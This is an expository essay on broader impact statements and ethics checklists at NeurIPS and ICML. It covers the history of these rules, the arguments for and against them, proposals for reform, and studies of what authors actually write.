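# ICML's required impact statement and whether such statements make researchers reflect

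## How NeurIPS introduced impact statements and replaced them with a checklist

An impact statement is a passage in a research paper on the work's ethical aspects and possible consequences for society. Two of the largest machine learning conferences have required authors to write one. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) introduced the requirement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has required a statement in every main-track paper since 2024, and provides a short text that authors may copy if they see no consequence that needs specific discussion. Supporters hope the requirement makes researchers reflect on harm, while sceptics expect boilerplate that could appear unchanged in almost any paper.

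A conference can impose such a duty because researchers need it to publish. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) note in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* that in computer science, unlike most other fields, conferences are a primary venue for publication and their reviewers judge whole manuscripts. According to the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for participants, reviewers assess the paper. An area chair finds suitable reviewers, leads their discussion and recommends a decision, working with a senior area chair. The program chairs, the researchers who run paper selection for one year, make the final decisions.

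### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using peer review to make authors discuss harm came before the NeurIPS rule. In *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), first published as a blog post in March 2018, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, as if medical researchers described a treatment without its side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that authors "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". For example, someone presenting a new blockchain system would have to discuss its energy use.

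Hecht and colleagues proposed that authors support each claimed impact with references to earlier research or reputable journalism. As a first test of which harms are "reasonable" to expect in a paper, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that has had significant media attention. They wanted conferences to publish papers even when the work would do more harm than good, but they wanted the research community to count a pattern of harmful projects against a researcher in decisions about jobs and tenure. They thought reviewers of grant proposals should be much harsher, because public money is at stake.

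The proposal also addressed two lasting objections to impact statements. The first was that nobody can predict how others will use a technology. Hecht and colleagues replied that researchers already make predictions when they promise benefits, and that some harms, such as job losses from driverless vehicles, were obvious years ahead. The second was that authors would write boilerplate. Hecht and colleagues discouraged this, but thought a stock paragraph about harm would still be better than the usual silence. That low standard makes sense if the aim is simply to have papers mention harms, but much less sense if the aim is to get authors to think.

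### The 2020 rule

NeurIPS adopted the section two years later, with much weaker enforcement. Its 2020 call for papers, reproduced in an online forum post titled *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, required authors to describe the "potential broader impact" of their research, meaning its ethical aspects and "future societal consequences". Authors had to cover both good and bad outcomes. NeurIPS (2020) did not count the statement toward the eight-page limit. In its FAQ for authors, NeurIPS (2020) also required the statement in the final version of accepted papers.

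*AI Ethics Statements*, by Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, records two versions of the rule for opting out of the discussion. The FAQ let authors write that it was not applicable if their work was "very theoretical" or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The document template that authors filled in was looser: "If authors believe this is not applicable to them, authors can simply state this". About one accepted paper in ten included such a statement.

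The organisers were less clear about whether a bad statement could lead to rejection. In the call, they reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers ruled out rejection solely for the broader impact statement in the FAQ, yet asked reviewers to check that authors had addressed the matter adequately. These rules are compatible if the research itself could be grounds for rejection but the statement alone could not. Reviewers could raise an ethics flag, a mark on the review form that sends a paper to separate ethics advisers, and 13 papers with strong technical reviews were sent to them. The program chairs rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact section or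 removed problematic data, so acceptance could still depend on a statement's wording.

### What supporters hoped for and what they feared

The organisers never spelled out precisely what the statements were for. Prunkl and colleagues, a group at Oxford, counted this among the rule's weaknesses and drew up their own account of what it might achieve, partly from the proposal by Hecht and colleagues. They named four benefits:

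- Anticipation. Researchers know their methods better than outsiders do, so they can foresee applications and technical limits that others would miss. They can also do it early, which gives regulators more time.
- Action. Once somebody has described a harm, researchers can look for a remedy or change the direction of their work, policymakers can act in advance, and the public can put pressure on companies.
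- Reflection and awareness. Writing about consequences makes authors think about them and draws readers' attention to them. In time a generation of researchers might choose its topics differently.
- Coordination. Read together, the statements reveal where researchers agree about risks and where they do not, and where they need help from other disciplines.

Authors can anticipate impacts and reflect on them alone, but action by policymakers and coordination require someone else to read the statement. Timing also limits the benefits. Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS rule with the committees that approve research on human subjects and with funders that ask about impact before they pay, both of which step in early. Authors submit to a conference after finishing the work, so if writing a statement changes their minds, they can still change how they present or release that work, but most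 other changes have to wait for the next project.

The list of possible harms was at least as long. Statements might be uninformative, biased or too speculative. Researchers might come to see ethics as a box to tick at the end, or take a short paragraph as proof that somebody had dealt with the risks. Some might resent the task, and the community might split along political lines. If shallow assessments crowd out serious study, an empty statement could do more harm than having none, which would undercut the claim that a boilerplate statement is better than no statement.

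Prunkl and colleagues had some evidence for their pessimism from a British experiment by Owen and Goldberg, in which applicants for a nanoscience grant had to list environmental, health and societal risks. Very few addressed environmental impacts, none addressed future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, the applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines. Machine learning researchers have similar gaps in training and more reasons to be brief. They face a deadline, their employer may not want risks in print, and a good statement hardly affects acceptance. More guidance would not necessarily solve the problem, because very prescriptive guidance can itself produce boilerplate.

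### The 2021 checklist

The 2021 program chairs dropped the compulsory section. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained that they had read authors' survey responses from 2020, followed a workshop on broader impacts and talked to researchers inside and outside the conference. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and "more flexibility in how they discuss this in their papers".

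The chairs responded with the paper checklist, a list of questions about reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable, and could add a short justification. The chairs put the checklist in the document template so that authors would see it while writing, rather than on the night of the deadline. This partly addresses the complaint that researchers treat ethics as an afterthought, although they still write the paper late in a project.

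With the checklist, a separate section on societal impact became optional, and authors could put the discussion wherever it fitted. The focus moved to harm. Ashurst and colleagues give the 2021 question as "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" The discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They encouraged authors to use the extra room for societal impacts, but authors could use it for something else, such as another experiment. Beygelzimer and colleagues assured authors that a "no" was acceptable for some questions and not a ground for rejection, and promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about harm. The assurance was sensible, because fear of punishment gives authors a reason to hide risks, but it also meant that an author who had given the matter no thought had little to lose.

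NeurIPS introduced ethics guidelines alongside the checklist. Until then, nobody had published what NeurIPS would treat as an ethical problem, so authors had to guess and ethics reviewers had no public criteria. In *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines*, Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2021) describe how a committee of machine learning researchers, AI ethicists and legal scholars expanded the notes given to ethics reviewers in 2020. One part of the guidelines covers harm to society, from physical injury to environmental damage. The other covers the conduct of the research, such as consent and personal information in data. Ethics reviewers could comment on a flagged paper, but only the program chairs could reject it, and only in extreme cases.

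NeurIPS (2025) and the current handbook both still say that authors need no section called "broader impacts" but should consider negative effects. The checklist itself is compulsory. In question 10, which again covers positive impacts as well as negative ones, authors must answer whether the paper discusses "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts of the work performed". The accompanying guidelines suggest topics such as disinformation, surveillance, fairness and privacy. An author who answers no or not applicable should explain why, but the guidelines set no minimum length, so one line saying that the work is foundational and has no direct path to a harmful application would be enough.

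One paper's answer shows how little the checklist's question about societal impact can require. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Rudoler, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for working out which hidden preferences a training procedure builds into a neural network. The researchers answered "N/A", which under the guidelines means the work has no societal impact. Yet their justification granted that the method could speed up the development of neural networks and so shares the risks of advancing AI, though "none of those are in any way specific to our work". The guidelines allow this, since they say a paper on a generic training algorithm need not point out that others could use it to make deepfakes faster. The justification shows that the researchers gave the question some thought, but it would also fit a great many other papers on how neural networks learn.

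### Criticism of the checklist, and a trial

In July 2025 the computer scientist Ben Recht attacked the checklist in a blog post. By Recht's count it had grown to about 3,800 words, twice its original length, with three times as many items. Recht complained that much of it was boilerplate that treated researchers like children. The main example was the guidance on statistics, which grew from a single line in 2021 on whether authors had reported error bars to a long paragraph by 2024 on how to calculate and describe them. Recht also noted that authors still did not have to release their code, and that the program chairs had presented the checklist as an experiment without ever setting up a control group.

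The statistician Andrew Gelman agreed with Recht about this checklist but not about checklists in general. *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (Gelman, 2025) called it "ridiculously detailed" and argued that a checklist's value depends on its contents and that compulsory checklists should meet a higher standard. Gelman also read Recht as opposing rules meant to improve research, and not necessarily rules for safety or public policy. On that reading, Recht's objection might not apply to the question about societal impact. In a follow-up, however, Recht (2025) advocated only one mandate: stronger norms of openness in code, data and models.

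Most of Recht's examples have nothing to do with societal impact, and length alone does not make the answers empty. The point about the control group is harder to answer, because NeurIPS required first the 2020 statement and then the checklist from all authors at once, which left no one to compare them with.

The closest thing to a test came in 2024, when Goldberg and colleagues offered NeurIPS authors a tool for filling in the checklist, built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They advertised it on the conference blog eight days before the abstract deadline. Authors who registered could upload a draft with its completed checklist. For each of the 15 questions, the software gave GPT-4 the paper, the author's answer and justification, and the official guidelines. The model then commented on the answer and rated it as either raising no significant concerns or needing improvement. Only the author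 saw the result. The team surveyed authors when they registered and again after they used the tool, and compared the drafts of those who uploaded a second version.

*Use of an LLM as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, by Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, reports that 46 of the 65 people who answered the second survey found the assistant useful, and that the same number intended to revise their paper or checklist. Before trying it, 59 of the 65 had expected it to be useful. The most common complaint was inaccuracy, followed by excessive strictness.

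The second drafts are better evidence than stated intentions. Authors resubmitted 40 papers, changing at least one answer in 22 of them and at least one justification in 39. More than half of the changed justifications at least doubled in length. Three authors changed their answer on broader impacts from "not applicable" to "yes". Goldberg and colleagues do not claim that the assistant caused these changes. Authors revise in the last week before a deadline anyway, and one of the 22 had uploaded a checklist with every answer still marked "to do".

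The authors who used the assistant were not typical either. They submitted 184 distinct papers to it, in a year when the conference received 17,491, and they had volunteered for extra feedback on a form that many researchers regard as a chore. The second survey was also optional. Those who answered it had started out about as hopeful as those who did not, which is some evidence that drop-out did not bias the results, but this comparison does not cover the great majority of authors who never signed up.

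Longer justifications are also weak evidence of better papers. When the researchers had another language model rewrite justifications without changing the paper, the assistant's scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. NeurIPS (2024) reports that the rewriting model had invented a description of hardware and a web address for code, and that the assistant accepted both. On the question about the conference's code of ethics, the assistant's verdicts on the same paper varied about as much between runs as its verdicts on different papers did. The trial does not answer Recht's objection, because it also had no control group and every author in it had to complete the checklist, whether or not they used the assistant.

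## What ICML has required since 2024, and the argument over it

ICML moved from a checklist to a compulsory statement, the opposite of what NeurIPS did. In its 2023 paper guidelines, ICML adapted the NeurIPS checklist and told authors to check their work against it. One question was whether they had discussed "any potential negative societal impacts", such as disinformation or loss of privacy. ICML suggested that authors look for a direct path to a harmful application, groups who might lose out while others gained, and harm from intended use as well as misuse. Reviewers had to take the guidelines into account, but authors did not have to write a separate section.

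### The 2024 rule

In its 2024 call for papers, ICML required a statement of the work's "potential broader impact", using nearly the same words as the 2020 NeurIPS call. The statement goes in its own section at the end of the paper, before the references, and does not count toward the eight-page limit. Unlike NeurIPS, ICML did not specify in its call that authors must cover both good and bad outcomes. The older list of questions, which covered harm, stayed online for 2024, but authors who read only the call could reasonably have written about benefits alone.

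ICML expected that many papers would need no substantial discussion, because their implications are the "well established" ones of advancing machine learning. Such papers may copy a two-sentence statement, which says that the paper's goal is to advance the field and that the work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encouraged authors to think about whether their paper needed more, and warned them that the statement would be visible if somebody later flagged the paper for ethics review.

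An ICML author who uses the template sentence does not deny that the work has consequences, whereas a NeurIPS author who answers "not applicable" does. But unlike the NeurIPS author, who should explain the answer, the ICML author need not give a reason. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the ICML author thought carefully and found nothing particular to report or quickly pasted in the text before the deadline.

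ICML's instructions for the impact statement are in its document template, so authors see them early, as with the NeurIPS checklist. But the template also includes a ready-made answer, and authors only have to delete the text around it to use it. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint about AI agents that create their own tools, still has the instructions under the heading "Impact Statement", including the ready-made sentence, and has no statement of its own.

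The 2024 program chairs gave a short reason for the requirement. In *ICML 2024*, Kolter, Heller and colleagues announced that they were setting up an ethics review committee to bring the conference "more in line with the practice at ICLR and NeurIPS". They mentioned the statement, which they called an ethics statement, as one item in the new review process. The ethics committee at ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations, another large machine learning conference) had discussed at least 20 papers in detail in 2023. ICML's ethics review followed current practice, but NeurIPS had already dropped its own requirement for an impact statement.

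The announcement doesn't mention making researchers reflect. If the statement is mainly for ethics reviewers, it makes sense to let authors use the template sentence when nobody is likely to flag their papers. This exemption is harder to defend if the aim is reflection, because authors decide for themselves whether they qualify, and those who have thought least about harm may find that decision easiest.

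### Two invented papers in review

Suppose two teams both use the template sentence. One is submitting a proof that a common training algorithm converges (settles on a solution) under weaker assumptions than earlier proofs needed. The other is submitting a method for cloning a person's voice from ten seconds of speech.

Neither team is likely to have trouble at submission. In its 2025 FAQ, ICML said it would not reject papers without review even if they had no impact statement, but that reviewers might take the omission into account. It published this a week after the deadline, so authors could not have relied on it. The 2026 FAQ has no such assurance.

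ICML also asks reviewers, under "Limitations" on the 2026 review form, whether the authors have adequately discussed the work's limitations and "potential negative societal impact". If so, reviewers can enter "yes". If not, they should suggest improvements. ICML tells them to reward candour rather than punish it. A reviewer of the convergence proof will probably enter "yes", while a reviewer of the voice-cloning paper may well ask why the authors did not mention fraud, and could also lower the score. ICML reserves the top two of its six overall ratings for papers with "no unaddressed ethical considerations", and lists unaddressed ethical considerations among its example reasons for giving the lowest.

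That reviewer can also raise an ethics flag, explain the concern and choose the expertise that an ethics reviewer would need. The categories are:

- discrimination, bias and fairness
- inappropriate applications and impact, such as threats to human rights
- responsible research practice, such as approval for studies on people
- privacy and security
- legal compliance
- research integrity, such as plagiarism
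- other concerns

NeurIPS (2022) used nearly the same list for its ethics review, with a further category for the evaluation of data and algorithms. Fraud with cloned voices would fit under inappropriate applications, and recordings of identifiable speakers might also raise a privacy concern. The legal category could also apply. ICML's *Research Ethics*, the guidelines for 2026, says that authors whose datasets contain copyrighted material should address this in the impact statement. If the team trained its system on commercial audiobooks, the template sentence would not meet the guidelines, even if no reviewer worried about fraud.

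The area chair decides what to do with a flag. In its 2026 instructions, ICML gives an example much like the convergence proof, in which a reviewer flags a purely theoretical paper because somebody could use the advance for harmful ends. The area chair can dismiss that flag without discussion if the result could serve many other applications equally well, so the first team has saved some time at almost no risk.

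For the voice-cloning paper, the area chair can ask the authors to discuss the danger more fully, or send the paper to ethics review if the problem needs outside advice. Two ethics reviewers then comment, if possible while the authors can still respond, and suggest remedies. The area chair works with the authors to make sure they carry out the remedies. If the ethics reviewers consider the problem beyond repair, an ethics chair acts as a third reviewer and the program chairs decide. As at NeurIPS, ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper themselves, but the program chairs can. ICML's 2025 call limits such rejections to "extreme cases". Flags for research integrity go straight to the program chairs without ethics review.

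The second team has therefore taken a real but small risk. Its score may suffer, and ethics reviewers will see that it said nothing needed highlighting about a tool for imitating people. But the most likely remedy is to add a paragraph that the team could have written at the start, and if no reviewer raises the subject, the team can keep the template sentence. A frank account of how criminals might use the method could even lead a reviewer who had not thought of such uses to flag the paper, so authors may doubt that candour will help them, despite ICML's instruction to reward it.

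### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The requirement itself hardly changed after 2024, but ICML narrowed the risks it expected authors to cover. ICML's 2024 *Publication Ethics* required authors to explain their decisions and possible mitigations "whenever there are risks associated with" their methods, applications or data. The 2025 version covers risks "directly associated" with the work. It strongly encourages mitigation where feasible, but does not require authors to comprehensively address risks from general-purpose methods that others apply in unforeseeable or speculative ways. ICML kept this wording in 2026.

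This makes little difference to the two invented papers. There was almost nothing to report about the convergence proof under either version, and impersonation is a direct use of voice cloning, not a speculative one. The change matters more for, say, a technique that halves the cost of training any large AI model. Such work is clearly dual use, meaning that the same result can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, but the researchers cannot say who will misuse it or how, so it is reasonable not to demand pages of guesswork from them. But general-purpose advances may together have larger consequences than any single application, and the narrower guidelines don't require any individual team to say much about them.

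ICML became more specific about the law at the same time. Its 2025 guidelines list practices that the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as building facial recognition databases from images scraped indiscriminately from the internet, and make authors responsible for complying with the Act where it applies.

ICML changed its review form twice between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 form had a question about limitations and negative impact, and its rating scale took ethics into account. In 2025, ICML removed the question and reduced the scale to five plain recommendations, from "strong accept" to "reject", which left the ethics flag as the only item on societal harm. ICML restored the question and the ethical criteria in 2026. None of the three main-track forms mentions the impact statement by name, so a reviewer could complete any of them without reading it.

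ICML made several smaller changes in 2025. It made the statement optional for position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do instead of reporting new results. In its 2026 call for such papers, ICML explained that the paper itself should discuss the impact. In 2025 it also began requiring a lay summary of each accepted paper. This short, plain-language account brings the research to a wider public but does not assess harm. On 8 May 2025, ICML added a link to advice on writing impact statements, originally published for NeurIPS 2020. This was more than three months after the submission deadline and a week after acceptance decisions, so the link could help authors only with final versions. The 2024 guidelines had already pointed to unofficial advice from the same period, though the call itself had not.

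In its 2026 call, ICML kept the requirement and corrected the grammar of the template sentence, which now has "none of which". Another change may matter more. ICML now publishes the original submission of every accepted paper along with the final version. Under the 2025 instructions, ICML did not let authors upload a revised paper during review, and it published only the final version. Authors could submit the template sentence and write a proper statement after criticism, and readers would see the reviews but not the original text. Readers can now compare the two versions, which gives authors a reason to take more care before they submit and lets researchers see whether statements improve during review.

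ICML had not published its 2027 call for papers by early December 2026. ICML's *Future Meetings* places the 2027 conference in South America but does not give the rules for papers.

### Hullman's proposal

In February 2024, the month of the first deadline under the ICML rule, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argued in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* that conferences were asking for the wrong kind of writing. Hullman had studied NeurIPS statements with Priyanka Nanayakkara and had found many of them fairly vacuous. Hullman found ICML's template sentence "slightly amusing" because it sounded like what authors would be thinking anyway, that their work is terribly important to society but unfortunately there is no room to go into it.

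Hullman suggested that authors discuss impacts in the related work section, where they compare their paper with earlier research, and cite critical scholarship there. They would start with what experts had already written about similar technology and add their own thoughts only where they saw a gap. The voice-cloning team, for example, might cite research on telephone fraud and then explain whether a ten-second sample makes that problem worse. Hecht and colleagues had also asked for references in 2018.

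Four weaknesses of the existing requirement led Hullman to this idea. Researchers have little incentive to be open about harm, so their statements lack depth. Scholars who study the harms of technology are under less pressure to say the minimum, and authors may find it easier to cite such criticism than to criticize their own work. Hullman accepted that this would not fully remove the incentive problem. Authors also cannot see how reviewers use the statement and dislike that a poor one might get their paper rejected, whereas they know what to expect if they overlook an important earlier study.

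The other two weaknesses concern expertise and timing. Machine learning researchers are good at technical problems, but most have no training in social ones, so Hullman thought they should consult people who do. Researchers also have no established way to consider ethics while they can still choose a different direction. Authors often write the related-work section early, so they might come across a problem sooner. Hullman was less sure of this benefit and doubted it would make much difference in many cases. The doubt seems justified, since even an author who writes that section first may already have finished the experiments.

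ICML's review forms support the complaint about opacity. In 2025, reviewers had to say whether a paper failed to cite any essential earlier work, but the only question about impacts was the ethics flag. Reviewers would therefore have scrutinized a discussion of harm more regularly as related work than as a separate statement. The move would have a drawback that Hullman does not discuss. Related work, unlike the impact statement, normally counts toward ICML's page limit, so the discussion would take up space that authors could use for results, giving them a new reason to keep it short.

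### The replies, and a proposed trial

Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that the requirement assumes authors are in a unique position to comment on harms before anyone deploys their work. Prunkl and colleagues had assumed the same. Hullman granted that authors understand the details better than most critics, but saw a contradiction in the requirement. If the consequences are so unclear that they need careful reflection, people who have never considered them before are unlikely to describe them well.

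The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because they have different knowledge in mind. The voice-cloning team knows how much audio its method needs and whether existing detectors catch the result, but it probably does not know how fraudsters choose their victims. A good assessment needs both kinds of knowledge. Hullman's proposal lets authors add what only they know, but it would fail if they only cited a critic.

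A commenter on Hullman's post expected exactly this. Authors would cite any critical paper they could find at the deadline and copy the same citations from one another, whatever their quality. Scholars would rush to write the standard critique of each technique, because the first one would collect citations for years. The commenter thought this already happened in deep learning, where authors cite a few well-known critical papers from around 2020 and ignore better recent ones. Truly new research might have no relevant criticism to cite. On this view, compulsory citations are worse than empty statements because they reward bad scholarship as well as waste time.

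Hullman conceded that required citations could create an industry of their own, but was less pessimistic about its scale because researchers with low-risk papers could presumably still opt out, as they can with the template sentence. Hullman denied being an advocate of impact statements, but thought they were probably here to stay, so conferences might as well make them less painful and more useful. For risky technology, Hullman hoped that citations would start a conversation between engineers and ethicists, but admitted that a rule for all authors might never achieve this.

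The opt-out addresses only part of the objection. It would keep pointless citations out of papers on convergence proofs, but the voice-cloning team would still have to cite somebody and could copy the reference from the last voice-cloning paper. Reviewers would need to know the critical literature to notice this, and their training is similar to the authors'.

The same commenter asked for evidence that impact statements had done anything except add boilerplate to papers. Many far more intrusive interventions have had little effect in social science experiments, the commenter argued, so the default assumption should be that impact statements have none. The commenter proposed letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement and checking a year later whether those papers had less ethical effects on society.

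Such a trial would supply the control group that Recht found missing from the NeurIPS checklist and that ICML's rule also lacks. ICML could experiment on its own procedures in this way, since *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 on reviewers' use of large language models (LLMs). Excusing a random half of authors from the impact statement would be simpler than that experiment.

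The outcome would be much harder to measure. Most papers have no visible effect on society within a year, and people would disagree about which effects were ethical. Random assignment by paper could also hide a real benefit, because many researchers submit several papers, and writing a statement for one might make them think harder about all of them. The two groups would then look alike even though the requirement had worked. A better experiment would assign whole research teams and record their decisions, such as whether they restrict access to a model or drop a planned project.

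Hullman suggested a smaller experiment in reply to a different commenter, who had proposed a study with graduate students. Hullman's experiment would compare authors who discuss impacts as related work with authors who write a separate statement, to see which group finds the task easier and writes better text. It would take far fewer resources and could settle whether Hullman's format is an improvement. But both groups would write about impacts, so it could not show whether asking researchers to do so changes their research.

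## What authors write in impact statements and checklists

The fullest evidence on what researchers write comes from NeurIPS in 2020, the only year it required a separate statement. That evidence is now dated, because most authors were writing one for the first time, with little guidance, and before chatbots such as ChatGPT had made the harms of AI a common topic.

### NeurIPS statements in 2020

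Ashurst and colleagues extracted the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. The shortest statement was "Not applicable". The longest, at 4,337 words, accompanied the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, and covered misuse, fairness and energy use. For some of the paper's authors, this analysis was their main contribution, and few research teams could spare people for such work.

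To count opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had made an attempt, and read the 361 shorter statements by hand. They classed 185 as opt-outs. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 24% in optimisation, but only 2% in applications and 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. This is roughly how opt-outs should be distributed, since the rule excused very theoretical work. The researchers were also somewhat encouraged that 75% of theorists wrote something anyway. But a statement longer than 60 words can still be boilerplate, so the 90% who did not opt out did not necessarily reflect.

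The team also found 74 of the short statements ambiguous between opting out and taking part, including one whose authors expected no effects beyond those "well understood by now". ICML later offered its authors a template sentence for stating almost the same position. The opt-out rate of 10% is therefore a poor guide to how many ICML authors use that sentence.

NeurIPS had told authors to cover both good and bad outcomes, but they leaned towards the good. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and "negative" and found an average of 4.6 positive and 3.6 negative words per statement. Ninety per cent of statements had at least one positive word and 80% had at least one negative word. The team called this a crude measure. An author may warn about surveillance or suggest a benefit to hospitals without using any of the words counted.

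Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sampled 300 impact statements and grouped their content into themes. Efficiency came up in 30% of statements, bias in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and effects on jobs in 6%. Machine learning researchers would discuss efficiency and robustness in a paper anyway, so some authors may have met the requirement without writing about unfamiliar topics.

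The statements also differed in how specific they were and how certain their authors sounded. Some authors left out negative effects, denied that there were any, or mentioned them only in passing. Ashurst and colleagues found a few who wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating.

Authors also interpreted the task differently. Some wrote only about consequences for their technical field, some only about new harms, and some only about roughly the next six months. Others answered the four prompts in the NeurIPS document template one by one. If authors follow a template that closely, ICML's decision to put a finished answer in its own template probably matters a good deal.

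### How long authors spent, and what they thought of it

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The great majority of the submitters had spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half had spent less than one hour, according to Ashurst and colleagues. Almost half said it was not challenging.

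More than three quarters of the submitters believed that the statements played no part in the decision on their paper, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another expected statements to become routine as authors looked to previous years' papers for "inspiration". But some supporters valued thinking about impact more than the statement itself, and one said that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

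Abuhamad and Rheault report that 83.8% of the submitters they surveyed wrote the statement with their co-authors alone. The remaining 16%, about six people, fall into one category that covers asking for outside help, accepting it, or taking some other approach. Ashurst and colleagues cite the survey as showing that 16% of respondents sought outside help. That would be a modest sign of the cooperation between disciplines that Prunkl and colleagues had hoped for, but the survey doesn't show how many of them asked for help.

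The sample was small and self-selected, because the survey circulated on mailing lists, Slack channels and social media. A short writing time also doesn't prove a lack of thought, since a theorist may need only ten minutes to conclude that a proof has no foreseeable application. For applied work, though, an hour or two leaves little time to consult anyone who studies the harms in question. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents wanted examples of good statements.

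### NeurIPS in 2021, when statements were optional

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues studied what happened after NeurIPS dropped its impact statement requirement. They searched the 2021 papers and their appendices for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact", and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 32.9%. They also read a dozen of the 1,566 remaining papers and found no discussions that the search had missed. They then analysed a random sample of 231 discussions.

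NeurIPS now asked about harm, yet 36% of these authors also wrote about benefits, and a few wrote only about benefits. Another 7.8% wrote that theoretical work has no impact on society. In 18% of statements, authors warned that using the method outside its intended conditions could cause harm. Liu and colleagues noticed that authors often left the problem to others. They urged practitioners to take care without saying how, deferred to future research, or argued that every paper in their subfield had the same problem. The last argument can be fair, since researchers who improve a general clustering method cannot settle all the privacy questions that clustering raises, but readers learn little from it about the particular paper.

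Authors rarely offered a remedy. Liu and colleagues found a proposed mitigation in 11% of statements and one already carried out by the authors in 2.2%, or five papers. In one of the five, the researchers cited the environmental impact of training transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, and presented their own faster algorithm as the mitigation. Since reducing computation is a normal technical aim, concern for the environment may not have prompted the work.

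About 90% of authors wrote more than an opt-out in 2020, and only a third discussed impacts in 2021. This drop doesn't show that compulsion made the difference, because the new focus on harm, the page limit, the checklist and the ethics guidelines all arrived at the same time. Some authors may have felt that a checklist answer was enough. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because Ashurst and colleagues collected a labelled section from every paper, while Liu and colleagues searched for key phrases.

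The drop is large enough to suggest that many authors in 2020 wrote statements only because they had to. Comparing the content of the two years' statements cannot show whether those authors thought about harm while writing, because those who wrote one in 2021 had chosen to. The voluntary statements in the main text were shorter, with a median of 113 words against 136 the year before, according to Liu and colleagues. The page limit may also explain this difference.

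### Recent checklists

Much newer evidence comes from the neighbouring field of language technology, where a large conference, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), published the checklists of all papers accepted in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 of them, 1,809 from the main track and the rest from a second track called Findings. Each checklist has 23 questions, which gave 73,922 responses. The researchers used a language model to extract the answers and found three errors in the 2,911 items they checked by hand.

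One compulsory question is "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed such risks, but do not make clear whether this includes those who answered "not applicable" as well as those who answered "no". Their other figures suggest that it does. They counted 223 "no" answers in the main track, about 12% of its papers, so most of the 53% probably chose "not applicable", for which EMNLP requires no explanation. Some of those authors will have had good reason, but the checklist gives no way to tell them from the ones who did not want to think about risks. ICML's template sentence has the same problem.

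Authors who answer "no" have to explain why, but 17.1% of those who answered "no" to the risk question left the explanation blank. Across all questions, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were blank or no longer than ten words. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that word count is a rough test, because ten words can be enough. The "yes" answers are not fully reliable either, because some authors who said they had discussed risks referred the reader to a limitations section that dealt only with technical matters.

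Many authors also contradicted themselves, for example by stating that the project used no datasets, code or models and then that the paper documents them. Jinnath and Zhao report in their abstract that 6% of checklists contain such contradictions, but their detailed results give 15.5% for main-track papers (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% for Findings papers. At either rate, a fair number of authors filled in the form carelessly. None of the contradictions involved the question about risks, which does not depend on an earlier answer.

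Answers to the same question can differ widely between NeurIPS checklists. *Scaling RL to Long Videos* (2025) justifies its "yes" on societal impacts by repeating the question almost word for word and adding "especially in the resource limited application". *ReviewGuard* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted peer review, reports identifying no negative societal impacts under one item, then says under the next that people might game the system by farming citations.

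Theorists can write better statements than either of these. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) presents mathematical limits on what certain models can do, and warns that somebody might cite them to certify a system as reliable for consequential reasoning instead of testing it on the actual task. The warning is one sentence long and would not fit an unrelated paper. These three examples do not show how common each kind of answer is, but the last one weakens the excuse that abstract work leaves authors with nothing to say.

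### Ethics statements in AI music research

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough comparison between optional and compulsory statements, based on two conferences and a set of well-known papers. The International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR) offers authors an extra page for ethics. At its 2024 conference, 37 of 133 papers used it, with statements averaging 169 words. Six of those statements reported only that an ethics board had approved the study, and two more did not discuss the work's ethical implications. The other 29 papers, 22% of the total, gave some account of possible harm.

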